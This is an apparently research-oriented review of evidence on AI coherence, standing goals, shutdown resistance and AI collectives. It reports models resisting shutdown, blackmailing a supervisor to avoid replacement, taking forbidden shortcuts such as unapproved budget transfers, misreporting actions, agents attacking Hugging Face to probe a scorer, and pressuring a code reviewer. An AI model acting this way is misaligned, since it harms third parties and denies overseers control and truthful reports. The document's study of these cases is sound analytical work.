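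Averaging several answers, known as ensembling, reduced the variance as statistical theory predicts. Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. For example, a model with a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3 has an error-incoherence of 0.75. Averaging 32 answers lowers the variance to about 0.009 and the error-incoherence to about 0.09. Hägele and colleagues note that ensembling is often impractical for an agent in the real world, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

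Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

The team also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They ran each network for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

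They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They still worry about goals that developers train for by mistake, and say their results make research on that problem relatively more important.

### What a high score can hide

A model with a bias² of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 is almost never wrong, yet its error-incoherence is 0.001/0.001001, or about 0.999. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on an online forum, uses a similar example to argue that a high incoherence score shouldn't reassure anyone about a model's goals. It also points out that a rock would count as extremely coherent.

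If a model fails a single pass/fail test with probability p, its bias² is p² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence, the variance divided by the sum of the two, is therefore 1 − p, which is its success rate. A model that passes 999 times in 1,000 has an error-incoherence of 0.999. Over several tests, error-incoherence also depends on how the failures are spread. A model that fails each of ten tests 10% of the time scores 0.9, while one that always fails the same test and passes the other nine scores 0, although both fail equally often overall. A maintenance team can therefore use the measure to judge whether to expect the same fault every time.

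This also helps answer one commenter's objection that the finding on length is trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. Extra mistakes don't necessarily raise the score. If the model in the example failed each of the ten tests 30% of the time, its score would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. For software repairs, the finding means that on longer tasks a larger share of the failures came from tests that the model sometimes passed.

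It is less clear whether longer reasoning causes the scatter, because models reason for longer on harder questions. Comparing attempts at the same question partly controls for difficulty, but another explanation remains. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long one can make any of them look plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then scatter more because of the questions, regardless of the model.

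*Latent Coherence* (2026) reports no such link for a different kind of consistency, which is whether a model's probabilities agree with one another. For example, if a model gives a drug a 50% chance of being toxic, a 10% chance of approval if it is toxic and a 70% chance if it isn't, it should give a 40% chance of approval overall. Of the seven models in this comparison, the two most consistent reasoned the least. When a change of wording made a model reason longer about the same question, its consistency did not measurably change.

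A deeper problem is that bias does not always indicate a goal, nor variance the absence of one. A model that always gives the same wrong boiling point for ethanol makes a consistent error, but it may not have a goal. A system can also pursue a goal by varying what it does. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses each move a third of the time, and a test that treated the same move as correct every round would count most of its play as random error. Similarly, a model repairing software might always try to finish early but skip a different part of the work each time. Its failures would be scattered across the tests, even though the goal of finishing early would explain them all.

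Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They describe a language model as a system that moves through a space of possible states, and say that systems that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all such systems, which roughly means that a system picked at random would almost never be an optimiser. The critique replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet developers routinely build them, because training does not pick systems at random. Critics of the power-seeking theorems, which count the goals that favour staying switched on, made the same point about training, but used it to argue against expecting AI to seek power.

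The experiment with the mathematical bowl is also weaker evidence than it seems. As the critique points out, the smaller networks missed the bottom because they couldn't reach it, not because they were aiming at the wrong place. In addition, the networks always chose the most likely next digit, so a repeated run from the same starting point would have ended in the same place. The variance in this experiment therefore measures how much the end points differed between starting points, whereas in the other experiments it measures how much the model's answers varied on the same task.

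According to the critique, coherence stayed the same or improved in most of the experiments as models got larger, but the abstract emphasises the exceptions. One commenter thought this was unfair, since the researchers had elsewhere described the relationship as inconsistent. The same commenter defended the general approach, arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goal would keep choosing whatever served that goal, so its failures would mostly be alike. Failures that varied widely would then be some evidence that researchers had not built such a system. This is reasonable if the system pursues its goal openly, but a system that hid its goal would behave well during testing, and the few errors researchers saw would be ordinary mistakes, which may well vary.

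In a reply to the critique, one of the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper calls its measure error-incoherence, and the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures. But the paper's abstract still predicts that AI systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, which goes well beyond what the measure can show.

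Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of coherence, which another commenter separated. The first is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could. The second is how much capability the system can apply to a single task. A company with ten employees may be better coordinated than Google, but Google can achieve far more. The people surveyed in 2023 may have been right that more intelligent entities are less coherent in the first sense, but the danger from a superintelligence would depend mostly on the second.

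### Do preferences become more consistent?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), by contrast, reported that more capable language models had more consistent preferences. The researchers repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes from a set of about 500, and checked whether a single utility function could describe the choices. They concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. This would bear on whether models have standing goals, because nobody had assigned the preferences and they carried over from one question to the next.

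Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They think a better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

To test this, they took statements from the earlier study and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A statement about an endangered species, for instance, might range from slightly slowing its decline to restoring it everywhere it once lived. They kept 100 ladders and had models choose between every version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passes on a ladder and comparison statement if it chooses each version over that statement at least as often as it chooses any worse version.

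When models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. But when they compared all seven versions with another statement, they passed only 59.5% of the time. The table shows six models' pass rates with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
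| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Consistency didn't rise steadily with size. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model was the most consistent, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, passed 60% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than the full GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Size is an imperfect guide here because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suspect this training may make them more consistent. Reasoning improved consistency in five of the six models but reduced it in GLM-4.5 Hybrid.

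The test's pass rates understate how consistent the models are, because a single reversal anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If a model independently had a 92% chance of going the right way at each of a ladder's six steps, it would pass only about 61% of the time, close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found.

The test can also be too lenient, because a model passes if its choices don't change at all as the statement improves. A model that always chose whichever statement came first would pass every time, because the researchers used both orders equally often and the statement would therefore win half its comparisons at every level. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a similar habit in one model, where the order of the options best explained its choices between short-term and long-term options. Claude Opus 4.6 had the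 highest pass rate in the ladder test, but its choices also changed unusually little from one level to the next, so its lead may not reflect more consistent values.

Consistency also varied by topic. Without reasoning, the models passed an average of 68% of the time for statements about life and species but only 38% for statements about personal freedom. With reasoning, these averages rose to 89% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text. If so, a more capable model might reproduce those disagreements more accurately without resolving them.

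Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, are more inclined to expect rising coherence. They cite the results of Mazeika and colleagues and the benefits of reasoning. They add that developers now train directly for consistency, for instance by rewarding a model for giving the same answer when an irrelevant detail changes. They also expect longer tasks to favour systems that respond to setbacks in a stable way, but acknowledge that the characters models adopt still drift over long conversations and work sessions. If they are right, future models may become more consistent because developers train them to be, even if greater size alone doesn't make them so.

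### Looking for a goal that nobody assigned

None of these studies shows that standing goals become stronger as models become more capable. METR's time horizon shows that models have become much better at completing long tasks that people assign them. The work by Everitt and colleagues and the grid experiments are also about assigned goals, and error-incoherence is about reliability.

Studies of preferences come closer to measuring standing goals, because they test for preferences that persist when a model has no assigned task. But a model gives up nothing by choosing between two sentences, and the choice changes nothing outside the conversation. A model may choose protecting a species over receiving more computing power, and still pursue neither when it has access to real tools. Inconsistent answers are equally hard to interpret, since a model could answer inconsistently about religion and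 freedom but still steadily pursue more computing power.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure could be used more directly, because it can test any goal that researchers think to propose. Suppose the drug designer completes 50 projects, and in each it has to choose between two plans that serve its assigned goal equally well, one of which leaves the robotic laboratory running afterwards. If it chooses that plan 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 per project, or about 9.6 over all 50. Its choices would then be about 15,000 times more probable if it favoured keeping the laboratory running than if it chose at random. The researchers would still have to rule out simpler explanations, such as a habit of choosing the first plan on the list, and a system that recognised the test might choose differently.

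The grid experiments included a small test of this kind. Some grids had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key 67% of the time. If it would otherwise have taken each route half the time, this gives a score of about 0.06 per run. The attraction to the key was weak, but it appeared in many different grids, and nobody had assigned collecting the key as a goal. To measure its strength, the researchers could lengthen the route with the key one square at a time until the model stopped taking it.

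## Have AI systems sought resources or resisted shutdown, and why?

Suppose an operator tries to switch off the drug-designing AI halfway through the mouse study, and the AI disables the switch. It may want to keep existing, regardless of its task. It may only want to finish the study, and would let the operator switch it off the next day. It may have misread its instructions and concluded that the study comes first. Or it may be imitating science fiction in which machines resist shutdown. Only the first explanation involves a standing goal, but the AI's behavior looks the same in all four cases. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change one thing, such as the wording of the instructions, and see whether the system still resists.

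Researchers have run such tests on language models since 2025. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation attacked real organisations, and investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why.

### Surviving or finishing the task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran what Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, the model was told that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. It counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

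Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He finds it more surprising that telling them to allow the shutdown didn't always work. The instruction cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when they said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

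A system that wanted above all to keep running would not stop resisting shutdown just because its prompt said that shutting down took priority over doing arithmetic. But wording should matter a great deal to a system that is trying to follow instructions and has to guess which one takes priority. These results don't rule out a weak wish to survive that clear instructions can override.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team followed up with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. The resistance disappeared when the team told the models how to shut down (by continuing to ask for the next problem). It also disappeared when the models were told that their operators were shutting them down to wipe them and install a more capable system. If a survival drive had caused the resistance, the prospect of permanent deletion should have strengthened it. The follow-up didn't include Grok 4, so it doesn't explain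 why that model resisted so persistently.

Thorstad adds that this was a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that one model accounts for most of the resistance. The second point holds only when the researchers had told the models to comply. Without that instruction, the three most capable models all resisted nearly every time.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025) provide better evidence for a wish to survive. A Claude 4 model had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic found at least some willingness to do this sort of harm in models from every major provider it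 tested. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

A model might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from achieving its assigned goal. Anthropic therefore ran a version of the experiment with no assigned goal, in which the replacement system had the same priorities as the model. Most models still used blackmail. In their stated reasoning, some treated self-preservation as important in itself, while others argued that losing a useful system would hurt the company or doubted the emails' description of the replacement. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes.

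*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to separate these causes by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. Suppose a model recommends replacing an old system with a better one when it has no stake in the choice, but gives reasons against the same upgrade when it is the old system. The task is the same both times, so an assigned goal can't explain the difference.

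### When a forbidden shortcut is useful

If instrumental convergence explains why agents gather resources or avoid shutdown, they should do so less when doing so doesn't help them. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this with seven tasks that resemble ordinary technical work. In one, a cloud service's budget is running out, and the agent has to keep the service from slowing down. It can scale the service back and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit an analysis before its machine is switched off for good, and it can interfere with the shutdown.

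Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The table gives results for six of the conditions, including some calculated from the reported differences.

| Condition | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 of 210 (1.9%) |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 of 210 (1.9%) |
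| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 of 210 (6.7%) |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 of 210 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 of 210 (0.5%) |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 of 210 (17.6%) |

In the two conditions that permitted the shortcut, models took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, so a habit of grabbing whatever is available can't explain most of these cases. The behaviour was instrumental in the sense that the models did it mainly when it served a purpose. The model in the grid experiments, by contrast, often picked up a key that had no use.

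That purpose was nearly always the assigned task. In 83 of the 86 cases, an audit confirmed that the model had taken a shortcut towards its task. The model's own text linked the shortcut to the task in 78 of these, and in 74 it had tried the official route first. When the official route to solving the budget problem was blocked, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

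Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none in 168 runs each. Advanced models can evidently do such tasks well without breaking rules. But if the runs were independent, zero cases in 168 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. Some models misreported their actions, for example by saying finance had approved an unauthorised transfer, but this could be either deception or a careless summary. The tasks were short and involved no long-running memory, so they were poorly suited to revealing a goal that a system might pursue over weeks.

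### Attacks on real organisations

The clearest case so far of AI systems acquiring resources that nobody meant them to have happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating agents on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve some data as proof. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the process, they obtained credentials, outside computing power and access to other people's systems.

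METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes the attack to narrower motives than its scale suggests. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to pass anyway. They soon worked out what data to submit, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. They hoped to find more information about the scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have earned full marks with the answers they already had.

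METR had an AI model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and classify their stated reasons for joining. An agent could have more than one reason. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. For about 60%, the main motive was to understand the scorer. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

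The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials come closest to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. Access to more systems seemed worth having because it might help with many things.

But many of the agents placed little value on their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own run or make them fail their task, because the results would help other agents. One reasoned that its own chances were already close to zero, so the sacrifice was rational. Agents also routinely shared discoveries that brought them no benefit. The assigned task didn't ask for any of this. One researcher suggested that earlier training to collaborate with other agents might explain it, and some agents may have taken requests from others as instructions. If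 anything in this incident looks like a standing goal, it is a disposition to help other agents, and that worked against self-preservation. (Whether so many cooperating agents should count as a single agent is a separate question.)

Unclear instructions might explain the behaviour in the maths test, but they also cannot explain the attack. Under the agents' instructions, only the specified flaw counted, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One decided not to take part, but ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Another continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. This fits the argument that rewarding persistence in training can produce systems that treat rules as obstacles.

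The UK's AI Security Institute had a smaller incident later that month. It was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, with internet access and with the developers' cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

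Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Mythos 5's rate of 21% (nine of 43 runs) is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often it would take such actions.

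AISI concludes that the agents were trying to complete the task it had set them. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that there was no solution within the permitted scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had explicitly told the agents not to deceive people, because AISI had assumed that trained models wouldn't need to be told.

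The two incidents partly resemble the results in *Instrumental Choices*, where blocking the official route made models about nine times as likely to take the forbidden one. An agent has more to gain from breaking a rule when it can't succeed legitimately, or believes it can't.

A case from China is harder to interpret. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an agent called ROME, which a team affiliated with Alibaba trained using reinforcement learning on tasks in isolated environments. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team caught the agent trying to mine cryptocurrency, which means using computing power to earn digital money, although no prompt had asked it to. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked this to instrumental convergence, but the mining would be an example only if it served a further goal,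 such as buying more computing time for the agent's task. The same alarms would have gone off if the agent had stumbled on mining while trying out many commands. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

### Playing a part

The training data of language models includes many stories in which a machine refuses to be switched off. A scenario with a 5 p.m. deadline and a compromising affair resembles these stories, so a model may continue it as they usually go. The maths test could also look like a game. The DeepMind team found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle and raised the possibility that getting past it was the real test.

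If models misbehave mostly because they are playing a role, they should misbehave less in ordinary situations. Forbidden shortcuts were rare in *Instrumental Choices*, which avoided dramatic threats, but its tasks also differed from the earlier tests in many other ways, so the comparison is weak. Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly mentioned a possible test, and the model took the shortcut in one of them. Eleven transcripts are too few to show whether suspecting a test changes behaviour, and a model may suspect one without writing it down.

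Imitation might also explain why some models try to protect other models from shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers observed this and suggested that models may be copying patterns in human writing, where people protect those they care about. The researchers also considered a general aversion to harming other agents as an explanation. In either case, a model could resist another model's shutdown even when it made no difference to its own task, which instrumental convergence wouldn't predict.

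Role-play is a less convincing explanation of the 2026 attacks, because many of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their assignment and gave practical reasons for attacking it. AISI describes the evidence in its own case as mixed, and can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A real person was reviewing the malicious code whether or not the agents were role-playing, so the explanation matters more for predicting what agents will do. An agent playing a hacker might stop if the setting no longer suggested that role, while an agent determined to finish its task would look for another route.

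### What a few striking cases can establish

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with 1970s research on whether apes could learn human language. It says that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdote and description, and lacked a strong theory. It urges AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes.

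Their criticism applies well to a single blackmail transcript, which shows that a model can produce blackmail in that situation but not how often it would or what caused it. To find the cause, researchers need a control, such as the same emails without the planned shutdown. Anthropic's version without an assigned goal is a partial control. *Instrumental Choices* goes much further by running every task under the same eight conditions.

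An incident has no built-in control, so its cause is harder to establish. METR's staff also had only six days to review over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so they may have made the attackers look more reasonable or better organised than they were. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

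The usual reply is that rare behaviour matters when capable systems do a lot of work. The lowest rate that *Instrumental Choices* reports for taking a forbidden but useful shortcut is about 1.4%. At that rate, a company that assigned 10,000 similar tasks a day would have about 140 violations daily. A single violation could also do serious damage if the agent had access to important systems. AISI says it can't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, but that what it saw deserves attention because it was possible, sustained and new. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last.

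This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't establish motive. A company that has caught an agent taking another team's budget has enough reason to restrict access to budgets, but it still doesn't know whether the agent would have taken the money if its own task had been going well.

### Convergence within a single task

A reader of the Planned Obsolescence post proposed a simpler explanation of the attack. In this account, the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating with other agents, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways of doing that. This is a modest version of instrumental convergence, which doesn't require an agent's goal to last beyond its task. Agents with a budget to balance, a deployment to finish or a network to break into all sought access or control they weren't supposed to have because it would help them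 complete those tasks.

The cases are much better evidence for instrumental convergence within assigned tasks than for a standing desire for power or survival. The main evidence for such a desire is the blackmail by models with no assigned goal, but it comes from the kind of scenario in which role-play is hardest to rule out.

How reassuring this is depends on whether developers can control how a system pursues an assigned goal. If instructions supply the goal, they can also set limits, and in the maths test a sufficiently clear limit nearly always worked. The opposing view is that a system that concludes on each hard task that more resources would help is about as dangerous as one that always has getting them as a goal. Developers can't list every harmful shortcut in advance, and more capable systems will find more of them.

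The evidence so far suggests that limits help but don't solve the problem. In a small follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, the two Gemini models took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. OpenAI's agents had a clear rule about which flaw to use, and many spent days trying to get around it. METR searched their transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human to what was going on, but none that had tried. One agent that considered it noted that there was no user to tell.

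## Would a superintelligence made of many AI systems act as one agent?

About 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and shared discoveries as they went, so it is hard to say whether they acted as one agent or hundreds. The same difficulty could arise with a superintelligence, which might consist of many AI systems that together outperform any human organisation, although none is superhuman alone. If such a group behaves like one agent, the arguments about goals and power apply to the group, whatever its members are like. If it doesn't, it could be a superintelligence that those arguments don't describe.

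### From many ordinary systems to a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues include groups of AI systems among four routes from AGI to superintelligence. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) they mean a system about as capable as a median human at most cognitive tasks. They conservatively estimate that effective compute, which combines spending on chips, chip quality and software efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. If that growth continued but AI systems never got past AGI, a company that can run 1,000 copies of a system today could run a million in three years.

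A million copies of an AI system can screen a million molecules at once, but they can't make a six-month safety trial finish sooner. Genewein and colleagues therefore leave open whether groups of AI systems would be superhuman at most tasks or only at those that divide up well. It is also unclear how much copies gain by working together. Human teams benefit from members who know different things, while today's AI groups often gain mainly from working in parallel. Copies of one AI chemist, for example, may all overlook the same side reaction.

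The AI systems could form a closely coordinated collective, in which very similar systems constantly share what they learn and a central planner can direct them all. Or they could form a market, in which varied specialists trade and prices determine who does what. The market resembles Drexler's AI services, except that people don't necessarily choose the plans.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that a group of AI systems could reach general intelligence before any single system does. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinator writes a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. They expect such groups to form because few jobs justify the price of the best model, which leads cheap specialists to multiply, and because standard protocols let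 them find one another. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. It could arise without anyone building it on purpose, and people might not notice it because no single system would pass a test for general intelligence.

### Consistent members, inconsistent group

Suppose three AI systems run a drug company and vote on which of three projects, A, B, or C, to pursue. One ranks them A-B-C, another B-C-A, and the last C-A-B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

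If the company is working on B, it will vote to switch to A, then to C, then back to B. If each switch wastes a million dollars of work, the company returns to B three million dollars poorer. As with the two systems that fought over the freezer, this is a money pump in which no member has inconsistent preferences to correct.

The company could hold only two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining project. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, the final winner is A, and if C faces A first, it is B. Whichever system sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the project, and what looks like the company's settled preference would be that system's preference.

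If the three systems ranked the projects at random, a circle would appear in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or one in 18. A circle can't appear if all three have the same ranking, so copies of one system should produce circles less often than a mixed group. Voting could even make copies more consistent as a group than they are individually. If each copy independently prefers A to B 60% of the time, a majority of 101 copies will prefer A about 98% of the time. But voting removes only the errors that vary between copies, as Hägele and colleagues found when they averaged a model's answers. If the copies share a mistaken goal, the group will pursue it more reliably than any one copy would.

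### Procedures that turn a group into an agent

Groups can have inconsistent beliefs as well as inconsistent preferences. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, the philosopher Philip Pettit discusses three judges who must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the original trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
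|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use inadmissible evidence? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Did someone force the defendant to confess? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Should the court grant a retrial? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority rejects each ground for a retrial while a majority still favours a retrial. The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two grounds and applying the law to the results. It then refuses the retrial, although two of its three judges favour one. If it votes only on whether to hold a retrial, it grants one but can't give a reason that a majority accepts.

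Christian List and Pettit generalised this problem in a 2002 paper, which *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012) describes as a main point of reference for a large literature. They proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent judgements if it treats all members alike and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. To guarantee consistency, a group must relax one of these conditions, for instance by letting earlier decisions overrule a later vote.

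In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that groups with suitable procedures can be agents in their own right. They say an agent needs a picture of the world, aims, and a way to act on them. A company's accounts, strategy and chain of command might meet these requirements. List (2021) compares groups with AI systems because both can be goal-directed agents that aren't human but affect society.

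A group of AI systems can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose a drug company must halt a trial if the drug is damaging patients' hearts, livers or kidneys. Three AI systems monitor the data. One finds damage only to the heart, another only to the liver, and the third only to the kidneys, so all three would halt the trial. If they instead take a majority vote on each organ, each kind of damage gets only one vote out of three, and the trial continues. Testing each system separately would not reveal this problem.

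Some philosophers object that talk of group agents hides who is in control. If the court votes only on the grounds, judge A can get the retrial she wants by claiming to believe that the confession was forced, which gives that ground two votes out of three. To predict the court's decision, we need to know what judge A wants. This objection matters most for groups of specialists with different goals, because copies with the same goal have less reason to mislead one another.

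### What firms and states have in common with AI collectives

Firms and states show that a group can plan for decades while its members disagree. Norway's parliament set up a fund in 1990 to invest oil revenue for later generations, and governments of rival parties have kept it going. The law preserves the fund's goal, so the officials who started it don't have to stay in office for it to continue.

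A group of AI systems could have a standing goal in the same way, even if each member had only week-long assignments and remembered nothing afterwards. Someone would only need to write down the group's aim and give one system the recurring task of drawing up the next week's assignments. The group could then spend ten years building a laboratory, even though most of its members never planned more than a week ahead. Keeping each system's tasks short therefore doesn't guarantee that the group has a short planning horizon.

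Firms and states also gather resources, even when their departments fight over budgets. But most stop far short of taking everything they could, partly because rivals and laws restrain them and partly because their own staff sometimes refuse orders, leak documents or resign.

The comparison with human organisations leaves out much of what would be new about an AI collective. In a firm with 10,000 workers where each manager supervises ten people, three layers of managers separate the workers from the chief executive. If each layer passes on half of the useful detail, an eighth reaches the chief executive. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could communicate directly with every employee, so a large AI organisation could be much more centralised than a human one.

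Copies can also share memories and learning. If one copy discovers that a solvent ruins a test, the others can get that result almost immediately. Copies with the same weights can also pool the changes that training makes to those weights. A collective could run a thousand copies of its best AI chemist in the morning and shut them down at night, which a firm can't do with its best human chemist. With more computing power, it could also run each copy faster.

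AI systems that share weights may not restrain each other as human staff do. Fraud in a human company usually needs several people with different characters to go along with it. If one copy of a model would falsify a safety report, other copies in the same position probably would too.

But AI agents in a group don't always go along with one another. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents quickly copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. They had no way to punish the cheats or reach the experimenters, who thought that such powers could have contained the cheating.

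### Would systems built as lone agents cooperate?

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) doubt that the usual way of developing AI will produce systems that work well alongside others. They call this approach "solipsistic" because it treats the world as fixed. Developers train a system on past data and test it on benchmarks that don't react to it, but once the system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response.

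In their opening example, three rival AI systems book restaurant tables in San Francisco and learn to make phantom bookings. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 tables, each system has 40 parties to seat, and restaurants choose at random among the requests. If every system requests one table per party, 83% of parties get one. A system that requests two per party raises its own success rate to 86% and lowers its rivals' to about 63%. Once the rivals copy it, all three systems get tables for only 66% of their parties, down from 83%, and about 21 tables stand empty because some parties hold two. No system can gain by going back to single requests on its own, because its rate would fall to 50%.

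Each system is doing what its owner asked. Trivedi and colleagues call such a strategy "self-undermining" because it exploits how others behaved in the past and so gives them a reason to change. They expect more capable systems to make this worse by exploiting patterns more aggressively and provoking sharper reactions. A single planner in charge of all three booking systems would request one table per party and fill every seat, so a coordinated collective can avoid this kind of waste more easily than a market.

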